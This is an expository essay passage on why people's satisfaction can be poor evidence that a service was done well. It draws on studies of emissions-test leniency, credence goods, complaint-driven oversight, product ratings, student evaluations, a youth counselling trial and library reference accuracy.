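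Competition raised pass rates for cars whose tests were easier to cheat on and had no effect on the others. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded most strongly to competition. Luxury car owners, who were less likely than others to switch stations when rivals were nearby, got no extra leniency.

Another comparison gives less clear results. It covers 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or university, and so had no customers to lose. Having more neighbours didn't raise pass rates at these stations, which Bennett and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But their estimates imply that pass rates there fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, roughly nine times the main effect and in the opposite direction. Competition for customers can't explain that fall. Vehicles in built-up areas may differ in some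 way that the adjustments missed, which could affect the main result too. Bennett and colleagues say that their results don't definitively prove cause and effect.

Stations had a financial reason to be lenient. About 42% of cars came back to the same station the following year, and failing the test made an owner 11% less likely to return, lowering the chance to roughly 38%. The study cites an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one popular model, about half of it gross margin. A drop of four or five percentage points in the chance of earning that $1,100 margin costs a garage about $50, more than the test fee. The loss would be smaller if customers also used other garages for repairs. Failing a car can bring in immediate repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere.

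### A larger effect in Chile

The effects are much larger in Chile, where the government decides when a new station may enter a local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare results before and after a rival arrived. Existing stations' pass rate for the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Their pass rate for the emissions part rose by about 5 points from 90%, so they rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the rival opened, as if stations were building a reputation for easy passes.

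Barahona and colleagues think the New York effect is small because most stations there already face competition, so one more rival changes little. They tested this by applying the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, and found almost no effect either. This suggests the New York figure understates how much competition increases leniency.

They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a rival entered, which is a surprisingly large increase. They cite a California study in which repairing cars that had failed inspection had no measurable effect on air quality. The change in pass rates is better established than its effect on air pollution.

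Stations also became more lenient about safety, by about as much as they did about emissions. Drivers' indifference to other people explains this less well, because bad brakes endanger the driver too. The researchers found no increase in accidents, perhaps because drivers still learn about the fault during the inspection and then repair it or drive more carefully. But a driver who is pleased that his car passed may still be worse off than if it had failed.

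In all these cases the inspectors understood their customers very well. A driver who gets an undeserved pass can correctly conclude that the inspector knew what he wanted, so his satisfaction isn't a false positive. It is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the inspector tested the car properly.

### Services that customers can't judge

Most drivers don't mind an overly lenient emissions test. In other trades, customers would mind bad service but can't recognise it. Economists call such services credence goods, a term Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The buyer may never learn whether he needed what he bought. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, contrasts these services with clothes, which people can inspect before they buy, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

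A good result often looks the same whether or not the service was necessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a garage that replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty. If drivers are equally happy in both cases, their satisfaction is not evidence that the repair was needed. Dissatisfaction can also mislead, since a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may later start to hurt. Writers on credence goods mostly worry about fraud, but an honest misunderstanding can go unnoticed in the same way.

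Customers often suspect that they can't judge what they've bought. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that people still worry after the expert has finished the repair and they have paid. A customer may therefore return to a garage despite being uneasy about its last repair, because there is no better one to go to.

Sending someone who can check the work is one way to detect lenient inspections. Bennett and colleagues describe a 2001 undercover audit in Salt Lake City that caught nearly 10% of emissions stations openly testing one car in place of another. Ordinary customers whose cars passed this way had little reason to report it. Barahona and colleagues cite a comparison from California, where state officials rejected cars more than twice as often as private stations did.

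Measurement records can also reveal cheating. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of cars dropped suddenly just above the legal emissions limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed. Owners could not all have repaired their cars that quickly, so inspectors probably adjusted many of the results.

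### When agencies rely on complaints

Audits are expensive, so an agency may wait for customers to complain instead. Prendergast (2002) argues in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that this works better when customers want the same thing as the agent's employer. For example, a restaurant owner and a diner both want the soup to be hot, so the owner can learn from a complaint that it was cold.

Customer feedback can do harm when customers and the employer want different things. A benefits office wants to pay only people who qualify, but nearly every applicant wants to be paid. Applicants who are wrongly refused have good reason to complain, while those who are wrongly paid have no reason to mention it. An official who wants to stay out of trouble therefore learns to approve applications.

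A hypothetical example shows how strong this pressure can be. An inspector has 100 doubtful cars, each with an 80% chance of being over the emissions limit. If he wrongly fails a car, there is a 50% chance that the owner complains and the agency finds the mistake. If he wrongly passes one, the owner stays silent, and the agency finds the mistake only if the car is among the 2% of passed cars it rechecks.

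If about 80 of 100 cars should fail inspection, an inspector who fails all 100 makes about 20 mistakes, and the agency discovers 10 of them. If he passes all 100, he makes about 80 mistakes, and the agency discovers one or two. He can therefore make four times as many mistakes and have a much better record.

If *p* is the probability that a car is over the limit, failing it gets him into trouble with probability 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and passing it with probability 0.02 × *p*. Failing the car is safer for him only if

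0.5 × (1 − *p*) < 0.02 × *p*

which means that *p* must be above about 96%. A careful inspector who only wants to avoid trouble will pass a car that is 95% likely to be over the limit.

The agency could recheck more of the cars that pass, but it would have to recheck more than one in eight before the inspector had a reason to fail the cars in the example. A stranger solution is to take complaints less seriously. If the chance of discovering a wrongful failure dropped from 50% to 10%, he would fail any car that was more than about 83% likely to be over the limit. But more owners whose cars he wrongly failed would get no help. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), Prendergast shows that ignoring some legitimate complaints can be an efficient response when officials would otherwise give in too easily. Agencies may also delay decisions or bias their oversight against consumers. People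 who deal with such an agency may find it needlessly hostile, but a friendlier one might make worse decisions.

Police officers can avoid complaints in a different way, by leaving people alone. *Drive and Wave* examines the Los Angeles police after a scandal led to stricter oversight in 1998. The ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% once officers became more accountable to the public, then returned to its earlier level after oversight weakened in late 2002. Arrests for drugs and prostitution, where there is usually no victim to complain if the police do nothing, fell by almost 50%. There was no such change at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which did not go through the same reforms. The fall shows that officers changed their behaviour a great deal, but not that policing got worse by the same amount, since some of the missing arrests may have been bad ones.

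An agent who gives in to avoid complaints has to know what people want from him. A record without complaints may therefore be reasonable evidence that he understood their immediate wishes, even if many of his decisions were wrong.

### Star ratings and product tests

Someone who buys a smoke alarm wants it to detect smoke, and so does everyone else in the building. Buyers' ratings should therefore be a better guide to quality for such products than in emissions testing. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) checked this by comparing Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products.

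The product with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Even when the ratings differed by more than a whole star, the higher-rated product did better only about 65% of the time, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. Average ratings also did not predict resale prices.

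Some averages were unreliable because they were based on too few ratings, and averages based on more ratings matched the tests better. But more ratings don't help if none of the buyers can see the fault. Almost none of the people who give a smoke alarm five stars will have had a fire. Hospital patients can at least judge how attentive the nurses are, but smoke alarm owners have few clues of this kind.

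Price can also distort ratings, though studies disagree about the direction. De Langhe and colleagues found that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than cheaper products with the same test scores. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes research in which people who paid more expected more and rated more harshly.

Simonson replied to the study in *Imperfect Progress*, arguing that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality, that buyers can combine them with other information, and that the study's conclusions are overstated. De Langhe and colleagues answered him and other critics in *Star wars* (2016). By their account, Simonson also questioned whether objective performance matters at all, Winer and Fader found the results neither insightful nor important, and Kozinets pointed out that the study covered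 little of the experience of buying and using things. They reject the first two criticisms and accept Kozinets's.

Simonson's doubt is reasonable for some products. A person who loves the look of her headphones may not care that another pair scored higher for sound, and in that case her five-star rating accurately reflects how well they serve her. The doubt is much less persuasive for bicycle helmets, child car seats and blood pressure monitors, which were also in the study. Hardly anyone would knowingly choose an inaccurate blood pressure monitor for its looks.

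Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, also found a weak link between Amazon ratings and test results. They studied 1,322 electronic products in 224 categories, all tested by the German organisation Stiftung Warentest. The test winner also had the highest Amazon rating in 69 categories, or 31%, according to TU Dortmund University's *Should We Trust the Stars?*. With about six products per category, picking one at random would find the winner at least 17% of the time, so the ratings probably contained some information. The link weakened the longer a product had been on the market and disappeared for older products.

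Ratings can also mislead because the people who gave them wanted something different. Someone who wants a powerful vacuum cleaner may learn little from the approval of people who wanted a quiet one. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned more if they chose products that suited them. Ratings raised earnings when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

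## Randomized evidence from teaching and youth counselling

Satisfied patients may differ from dissatisfied ones before they see a doctor. One way round this problem is to assign people to services at random. If a college randomly assigns students to lecturers, a popular lecturer's students will be about as able and hard-working as an unpopular lecturer's. Any large difference in what the two groups later know is then probably due to the teaching. Researchers can't randomly assign satisfaction, though, so they compare averages for whole groups, as the ambulance study did with hospitals.

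### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The United States Air Force Academy routinely uses an algorithm to assign students at random to classes in each required course, and students can't choose their professors. All classes in a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams at the same time. Calculus professors share the marking, with one marking the first question for every student, another marking the second, and so on, so a professor can't do much to raise his own students' grades by marking generously. All students, including humanities majors, must later take courses that build on introductory calculus, such as physics and aeronautics.

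*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. For each professor of introductory calculus, it estimated one effect on students' grades in that course and another on the same students' grades in later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's calculus grade by only about half a mark out of 100, and the effect on later grades was about as small.

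They then compared these effects with professors' average scores on the student evaluation forms.

| Question on the evaluation form | Effect on calculus grades | Effect on grades in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount you learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Clear, well-organized instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the instructor's questions and problems | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Instructor's knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
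| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |

Each figure is the difference in professors' effects associated with one extra point on the question, measured in standard deviations among professors. Professors whose students reported learning a lot raised grades in the calculus course itself, but their students did slightly worse afterwards. Each extra point on that question was associated with a later loss of about a quarter of a mark out of 100. The professor who ranked last for later grades ranked sixth best on student evaluations.

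Students of more experienced professors showed the opposite pattern, with lower grades in calculus and higher ones later. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors, who can see the exam in advance, teach more closely to it, while experienced ones teach a broader course that gives students a deeper understanding. Students might also pick up poor study habits from a course that makes calculus seem easy. Alternatively, students with disappointing calculus grades might work harder afterwards, in which case the low-rated professors would not have taught them more.

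The negative figures in the table are less secure than they look. The variances that Carrell and West report imply a correlation of only about −0.15 between a professor's effect on calculus grades and effect on grades in later courses, and the data are also compatible with a positive correlation. Yet when they ranked professors by their estimated effects, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.68. This is probably because their model also allows for luck that a whole class carries from one course to the next, such as an unusually keen group of students. Shared luck can't explain why a class did better in calculus than afterwards, so such a gap raises the professor's estimated effect on calculus and lowers the estimated effect on later courses. Professors can then seem good at one and bad at the other even if they aren't, which could make the link between ratings and later grades look more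 negative than it is.

A 2008 version of the paper also covered chemistry and physics. In its abstract, Carrell and West say only that evaluations are "poor predictors" of later achievement across all subjects, which is the safer conclusion. Evaluations were some guide to how well a professor prepared students for the exam, but little or no guide to how well prepared they were for later courses as a result of his teaching.

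Whether a high rating was misleading also depends on what the student wanted. Suppose one student plans to major in history and needs only to pass calculus, while another wants to design aircraft. Their professor drills them for the exam, and both rate him highly. The first student's rating is accurate because he gave her what she needed. The second student struggles in aeronautics a year or two after submitting her rating, and she may never connect her difficulties with his teaching.

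### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

Carrell and West could only guess at what the professors did differently. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues controlled the teaching. Late in an introductory physics course at Harvard, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes. In the first class, on objects at rest under balanced forces, one group heard a lecture and the other had an "active" class. The groups swapped for the second class, on fluids. The researchers later repeated the experiment with other students, for a total of 149.

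Both groups had the same handouts and slides. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems, trying to present them as smoothly as possible, while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and helping. The instructor then gave them the same full solution that the lecture group received.

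After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the teaching in the lecture more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way.

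A rough calculation shows how misleading one student's satisfaction would be. If a student counts as satisfied when her feeling of having learned is stronger than the typical lecture student's, half of the lecture students are satisfied. About 29% of the students in the active class are satisfied too, assuming that these feelings follow a bell curve. The likelihood ratio of satisfaction for the better class (active) against the worse one (lecture) is therefore 0.29 / 0.50 = 0.58. If a student was equally likely to have been in either class, learning that she was satisfied raises the chance that she was at the lecture to about 63%.

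Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook effort for failure. Struggling with a problem made them aware of what they didn't understand, whereas a smooth explanation let them feel they were following. Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. None complained about working in groups.

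The survey answers offer only weak support for this explanation. Students who called the instructor effective felt they had learned more, and once the researchers took this into account, the type of class made no significant difference to that feeling. But students who feel they have learned a lot will probably call the instructor effective for that reason. An earlier experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite is more convincing, because it varied only the delivery. People watched a five-minute video of either a fluent speaker or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the fluent speaker expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount.

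Beginners may rely on smoothness because they have little else to judge their learning by. A student can't notice that she has misunderstood how pressure changes with depth unless she already knows some of the physics she is trying to learn. In the Harvard experiment, the feeling of learning matched test scores better among students who already knew more physics.

### What happens when students know about the illusion

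In a later course that used active teaching throughout, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start about the evidence for it, including the finding that a feeling of learning can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. Deslauriers and colleagues call this a success, but they describe no comparison group that took the same course without the talk. Students may instead have changed their minds because they did well in the exams.

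There is some reason to think they would have. In an article published by Harvard (2019), Deslauriers said overall course evaluations went up in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. After a single class, students have little to judge by except how it felt, but over a semester they also see their marks. For this reason, he and his colleagues recommend giving an exam as early as possible.

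Other studies suggest that the illusion is common among undergraduates but far from universal. In the survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The students were not randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, did randomize tutorial groups. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data gained more knowledge and confidence than students who only heard about the experiment, but they were no more satisfied. Only 39 students filled in the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

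Medical students reacted differently. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, they felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They had already finished at least one degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. The subject matter also differed.

These results partly support people who defend student evaluations. Students at the Air Force Academy gave higher ratings to professors who raised their grades in the current course, and Harvard students seem to have come to accept a better method after using it for a semester. But Uttl, White and Gonzalez concluded in a 2017 meta-analysis, which Deslauriers and colleagues cite, that ratings and student learning are not related. A meta-analysis averages over many courses, so it can hide some where ratings are informative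 and others where they mislead, though a dean who sees only the ratings usually can't tell which kind of course she is looking at.

Mistaken dissatisfaction can do harm if people act on it. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching eventually went back to lecturing, many because students complained. The instructors may have understood that their students wanted to learn physics, but taken the complaints as a sign that they were failing to teach it. Retraining an AI model because users gave low ratings to its accurate answers would be a similar mistake.

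### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The physics students took their test minutes after the class, but when a service is meant to improve a whole life, the results take much longer to appear. In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician at Harvard, set up an experiment in working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, to test whether the steady friendship of an adult could keep boys out of crime.

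*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how the experiment worked. The boys were aged 5 to 13, and about half were "difficult" and half "average". Psychologists matched them in pairs on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to drop some pairs in 1942, leaving 253.

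Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the men, by then in their forties, and asked those who had had counsellors whether the programme had helped them. Two thirds of those who replied felt that it had (McCord 1990, *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*). But McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, found from records that 42% of the men who had had counsellors had a bad outcome, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. A bad outcome meant a conviction for a serious crime, death before the age of 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression.

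Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* lists further ways in which the men from the programme did worse. Among men who had committed at least one crime, those from the programme were more likely to have committed another. They were also more likely to have a stress-related illness such as high blood pressure, and to find their work unsatisfying. The programme group did not do better on any outcome.

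### Whether the programme did harm

With groups of this size, the gap of ten percentage points is uncertain by about eight points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, also point out that McCord's first report, in 1978, did not compare the boys pair by pair. When she couldn't trace a man, she did not leave out the boy matched with him, so the two groups may no longer have been quite alike. This objection doesn't apply to her 1981 analysis, which did use the pairs.

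A more awkward problem is that the groups may have differed from the start. Welsh and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Gottfredson, who found small differences in favour of the boys without counsellors on 19 of 20 characteristics. This is less damning than it sounds, because such characteristics tend to go together, so a few boys from very troubled homes could account for many of the differences. But some of them could still matter. Before the programme began, 38% of the boys who got counsellors had no father at home, compared with 32% of the others, though their fathers were less likely to be unemployed (8% against 19%). Random assignment makes large differences unlikely, but it can't guarantee that two groups of 253 will match on everything.

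The evidence on deaths has weakened over time. McCord found more deaths before the age of 35 among the men who had had counsellors. Welsh and colleagues found that by the end of 2017, when the survivors were in their eighties or nineties, 91% of the counselled men had died, compared with 85% of the others. In the matched pairs for which they could trace both men, the risk of having died was 1.05 times as high for the counselled man (interval 0.99 to 1.11). They conclude that the harm McCord observed did not persist.

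That ratio is not very informative, because nearly everyone in both groups had died, and it would reach 1 once everyone had, even if the programme had taken years off the men's lives. Comparing when they died is more useful. At any given age, the men from the programme died at 1.18 times the rate of the others (interval 0.98 to 1.41), which is compatible with no harm and also with fairly serious harm. The median age at death was 69 for men from the programme and 70 for the others.

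The figures for early deaths cast more doubt on McCord's finding. A real excess of early deaths should still appear in the new data, because later deaths don't change how many men died young. Welsh and colleagues counted 18 deaths before the age of 40 among the men who had had counsellors and 14 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, the programme may have harmed the boys or had no effect, and it is hard to find any sign that it achieved what Cabot hoped.

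### What might have caused the harm

If the harm was real, one possible cause is disillusionment. McCord suggested in 1981 that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to meet them, which left them disillusioned as adults. A boy who gets used to an educated adult taking an interest in him may find a factory job harder to accept, which would fit the men's complaints about their work.

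Northeastern University gives more weight to another of her hypotheses, that the boys were a bad influence on each other. Almost half the boys in the programme went to summer camp, where they could win admiration by boasting about thefts or fights. If this is right, the camps may have been the most harmful part of the programme, though many of the boys presumably enjoyed them.

Under either explanation, the counsellors could have understood everyone's goals correctly. Most parents presumably wanted their sons to grow up healthy and stay out of prison, and the counsellors wanted the same. Their mistake would have been about how to achieve this, and the men's gratitude didn't reveal it.

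In the group without counsellors, 32% had one of McCord's bad outcomes. If the men who had counsellors would have fared the same without the programme, it can have prevented such an outcome for at most 32% of them, about half of the two thirds who said it had helped. It could have helped that many in this way only if it also caused every bad outcome that did occur among the men who had counsellors.

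Many of the men may have used "helped" to mean things like a counsellor teaching them to read, or taking them swimming after their father had left. That did them some good whatever happened to them at 40, and they can judge it reasonably well. They are much less able to judge whether the programme kept them out of prison, because they can't know how they would have turned out without it.

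## Library users satisfied with wrong answers

A librarian's answer is much easier to check than the effect of a counselling programme. If someone asks for the population of Montana, anyone with an almanac can see whether the librarian got it right. Researchers have therefore tested reference librarians, who help visitors find information, by sending people to ask them questions with known answers. Libraries are also a good place to study misread goals, because visitors often ask for something other than what they want to know.

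### How a need becomes a question

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels that a need for information passes through before a librarian hears about it. The example in the table is invented.

| Level | What the visitor has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction that she probably can't put into words | Unease about the smell in her cellar |
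| Conscious need | A rambling description in her own mind | Something is growing on the wall, and her son keeps coughing |
| Formalized need | A clear statement of what she wants to know | Which household moulds make children cough? |
| Compromised need | A question shaped to fit what she thinks the library can supply | "Where are your books on home repair?" |

The librarian usually hears only the last of these. Taylor says he should work back from it to what she wants to know. If he just points to the home repair shelf, he has misread her goal, but she will probably thank him anyway because he did what she asked.

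Taylor interviewed librarians who worked with scientists and engineers. One visitor had asked whether a certain place existed when he needed information about rat repellents. Most of the librarians thought it essential to ask why visitors needed information, because they found that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. One described his frustration with less thorough visitors when "you know you haven't gone far enough, yet they are satisfied".

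In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, Pikas (2007) points out that Taylor doesn't explain how he chose the librarians or analysed the interviews, and that the four levels come from his earlier work. The levels describe the problem usefully, but they don't measure how often librarians get it wrong.

In *The Performance of Professionals and Nonprofessionals in the Reference Interview*, Halldorsson and Murfin (1977) sent investigators to two university libraries with instructions to seem confused and hide what they wanted. One, for example, wanted a quotation from Aristotle but asked where the philosophy books were. Professional librarians asked a follow-up question about the specific need in 19 of 21 such cases, and non-professional staff in 13 of 21. Some of the failures would have looked like good service. When an investigator asked for an almanac to literature, the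 wrong kind of book for the purpose, non-professional staff tended to take the investigator to the catalogue and help look one up.

Halldorsson and Murfin also cite an observational study of real visitors to an academic library, in which 25% of questions were indirect in this way and staff resolved 73% of those. If both figures are right, staff missed the real need behind about 7% of all questions. Neither study compared these results with visitors' satisfaction, so neither gives a likelihood ratio.

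### How often librarians give wrong answers

Most later tests used questions that needed less interpretation. In unobtrusive testing, researchers train people, called proxies, to pose as ordinary library users, and the librarians don't know which questions are tests.

The best-known test of library reference answers is in a 1986 article by Hernon and McClure, which Tewell (2010) reviews in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*. Library science students asked 15 questions about government documents at each of 26 public and academic libraries, and staff answered 241 of the 390 correctly (62%). Earlier tests had produced figures between 50% and 62%, and Hernon and McClure summed up all this research as the "55 percent rule".

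Some of these failures would be much easier for a real user to notice than others. *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989) breaks down the 149 questions that staff failed to answer correctly. In 30 cases they said they didn't know and suggested nobody else, and in 23 they wrongly claimed that the library had no suitable source. A user in either situation knows that she has no answer. In the other 96 cases the staff gave wrong information, which a user would have had no obvious reason to doubt. These cases made up 28% of the 337 in which staff supplied an answer.

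The 55 percent rule has serious problems. *Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) describes an objection by Hubbertz that the accuracy rate depends on how hard the questions are. Researchers commonly discard questions that nearly every library or hardly any library answers correctly, which almost guarantees a middling rate. Agosto and Anderton phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five easy questions, such as the French word for "chiropractor", and got correct answers to 94% of them. A Canadian study they cite asked difficult questions about current affairs and got correct answers to only 34% of them.

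Real users' questions may be easier than the usual test questions. Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006) report in *Peer review of chat reference transcripts* that Saxton and Richardson found accuracy of over 90% when they used a random sample of questions people had asked at reference desks.

The rate also depends on what counts as correct. Dudak's *The Myth of Half Right Reference* recounts a 1983 test in Maryland that put 2,400 questions to public libraries. The original researchers counted only complete answers given directly, which made up 55% of the total. Dudak adds cases where the librarian gave the user a source containing the answer, directed the user to it within the library, or sent the user elsewhere, which raises the figure to 80.7%. The first two additions are reasonable, because most people would be happy to be handed the right book. Counting every referral as correct is too generous,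 since the user still has no answer. Without those referrals, the figure is about 73%.

Librarians can therefore reject the claim that they are wrong half the time. But outright wrong answers matter most for judging satisfaction, because users are least likely to notice them. In Maryland, 136 users got a wrong answer and 1,317 got a complete, correct answer directly. Leaving out partial answers, about 9% of the direct answers were wrong. That is much better than 28%, but still a lot for people who have no reason to check.

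### Do friendlier librarians give better answers?

In *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, Elzy, Nourie and colleagues (1991) scored librarians' accuracy and manner separately. They paid 20 students to ask 19 librarians at Illinois State University a total of 190 questions, about ten per librarian. Some questions were factual, such as who was secretary of state when Sumner Welles was his assistant, and others were requests for material, such as articles about a short story.

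The researchers later checked each result and gave it up to 15 points for accuracy. In 58 cases the librarian gave a complete and correct answer. In another 53 the librarian directed the student to a source or person that provided one, so 58% of the questions were successful if these referrals are counted. In 36 cases the student got a wrong answer, an unsuitable source or an unhelpful referral. The students rated the librarian's manner from 0 to 10 on 24 questions, such as whether the librarian looked approachable and was friendly.

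The two scores had a correlation of only 0.25, so accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how students rated a librarian's manner. Students also gave higher ratings to librarians who spent at least four minutes with them, although time spent had no appreciable relationship with accuracy. A librarian who spends longer with a student but gives a wrong answer may therefore be rated higher than one who quickly gives the right answer.

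Ratings look more useful when averaged for each librarian. Elzy and colleagues print both average scores for all 19, and the correlation between them works out to about 0.62. With so few librarians, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, but it is probably higher than for single encounters. As with hospital scores, averaging removes much of the luck, such as which student asks which question on which afternoon. The head of a library could therefore learn something from a year of ratings.

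Even the averages would mislead the head of the library about some librarians. One had the fourth-lowest score for manner but the fourth-highest for accuracy. Another ranked third for manner but was slightly below average for accuracy.

These ratings are an imperfect substitute for satisfaction. The students were rating how librarians treated them, and a user can like a librarian and still be annoyed about the answer. The students also didn't need the information themselves. A student who is paid to ask about Sumner Welles won't later find that the answer doesn't help with her essay. Whitlatch adds that proxies give librarians few of the clues real users give about their goals, so these tests may make librarians look worse than they are.

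### What real users say

Jardine (1995), in *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story*, surveyed 100 real users at the University at Albany just after a librarian had helped them. Ninety-nine said they would go back to the same librarian. Six did not report a satisfactory answer, yet five of those six were "very satisfied" with the librarian. Fewer than three quarters of the users who did report a satisfactory answer were "very satisfied". The librarians were clearly able to please people without answering their questions, though six people are too few to show that failure makes users happier.

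Three of these users said the librarian wasn't at fault because the information wasn't available. They may have been right, but in Hernon and McClure's test, staff wrongly told 23 people that the library had no source, and a real user who believed this might well have been just as forgiving. Jardine didn't check whether the answers that satisfied the other 94 users were correct.

People who know more about library work seem harder to please. Jardine cites a study by Joan Durrance in which library science students posed as users at various libraries, and only 60% to 64% said they would return to the same librarian. Some of the difference from Albany may be because the libraries differed or because the Albany librarians knew about the survey. But a trained observer can also recognise when a librarian has chosen a poor source, which most users can't.

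In *Models of User Satisfaction* (1993), Rachel Applegate uses the term "false positives" for users who are satisfied with poor results. The term covers more than misread goals, because a librarian can understand a question and still get the answer wrong. Applegate separates material satisfaction (whether users got what they asked for) from emotional satisfaction (how they feel about it). Users' feelings also depend on what they expected and how the staff treated them, so they can leave happy with a poor answer.

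In a survey of five university libraries in California, Whitlatch compared the user's questionnaire with the librarian's after each of 257 conversations. She reports that 66% of users found what they needed, 75% were very highly satisfied, and 57% fell into both groups. So about 86% of those who found what they needed were very highly satisfied (57 out of 66), compared with about 53% of the others (18 out of 34). Learning that a user is very highly satisfied therefore raises the chance that she found what she needed from 66% to 76%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6.

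That is useful evidence, though weaker than one might expect given that users judged both things themselves. The ratio would probably have been closer to 1 if Whitlatch had checked the answers independently, because users who unknowingly received wrong information would have reported success.

A better questionnaire can help with failures that users notice. Murfin and Gugelchuk's *Development and Testing of a Reference Transaction Assessment Instrument* describes a form designed on the theory that people can report whether they found what they wanted separately from how pleased they were overall. Bunge's *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success* gives results from 90 libraries that used a version of the form. A question counted as successful only if the user found exactly what she wanted and was completely satisfied with the information. By this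 standard, 60% of questions in public libraries and 56% in academic ones succeeded, far below the 99% of Albany users who would return to the same librarian.

These figures are close to the 55 percent rule, but they don't show that users can tell when an answer is wrong, because two groups of people can report similar success rates without agreeing about which answers were good. Bunge warns that users often don't know what information a librarian could have given them, and so report satisfaction with answers that are inaccurate or out of date.

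### Whether users want accuracy

Some librarians reply that accuracy isn't what users care about most. Whitlatch cites Duane Webster's suggestion that users often seem to value convenience and speed more. In her own survey, only 11% of questions were about a specific fact, and most people wanted material on a subject or help using the library. Elzy and colleagues say they have "little sympathy" with the view that accuracy is of little concern to users.

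A student whose essay is due at five o'clock may sensibly prefer a decent article now to an excellent one tomorrow. If the librarian understands this and finds her a decent article, her satisfaction is a fair sign that he served her well. But she presumably doesn't want a wrong date in her essay, and if the librarian gives her one, she may submit the essay without ever finding out.

Experts can be careless in the same way. One of Taylor's librarians supplied chemists and engineers with papers that sometimes gave different figures for the same property. He estimated that only about 1% of these chemists and engineers evaluated the evidence. The others took the first figure in the pile, averaged all the figures or chose the one that best fitted their own. Callers to public libraries often can't check an answer. In 86 of Agosto and Anderton's 125 calls, the person who answered didn't give a source.

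## People who do not notice that their choice was swapped

Most library users who get a wrong answer can't recognise it without looking it up. Psychologists have tested people who only had to remember what they had chosen a few seconds earlier, and many still didn't notice that their choice had been swapped. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) named this effect choice blindness in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

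### Choosing one face and explaining another

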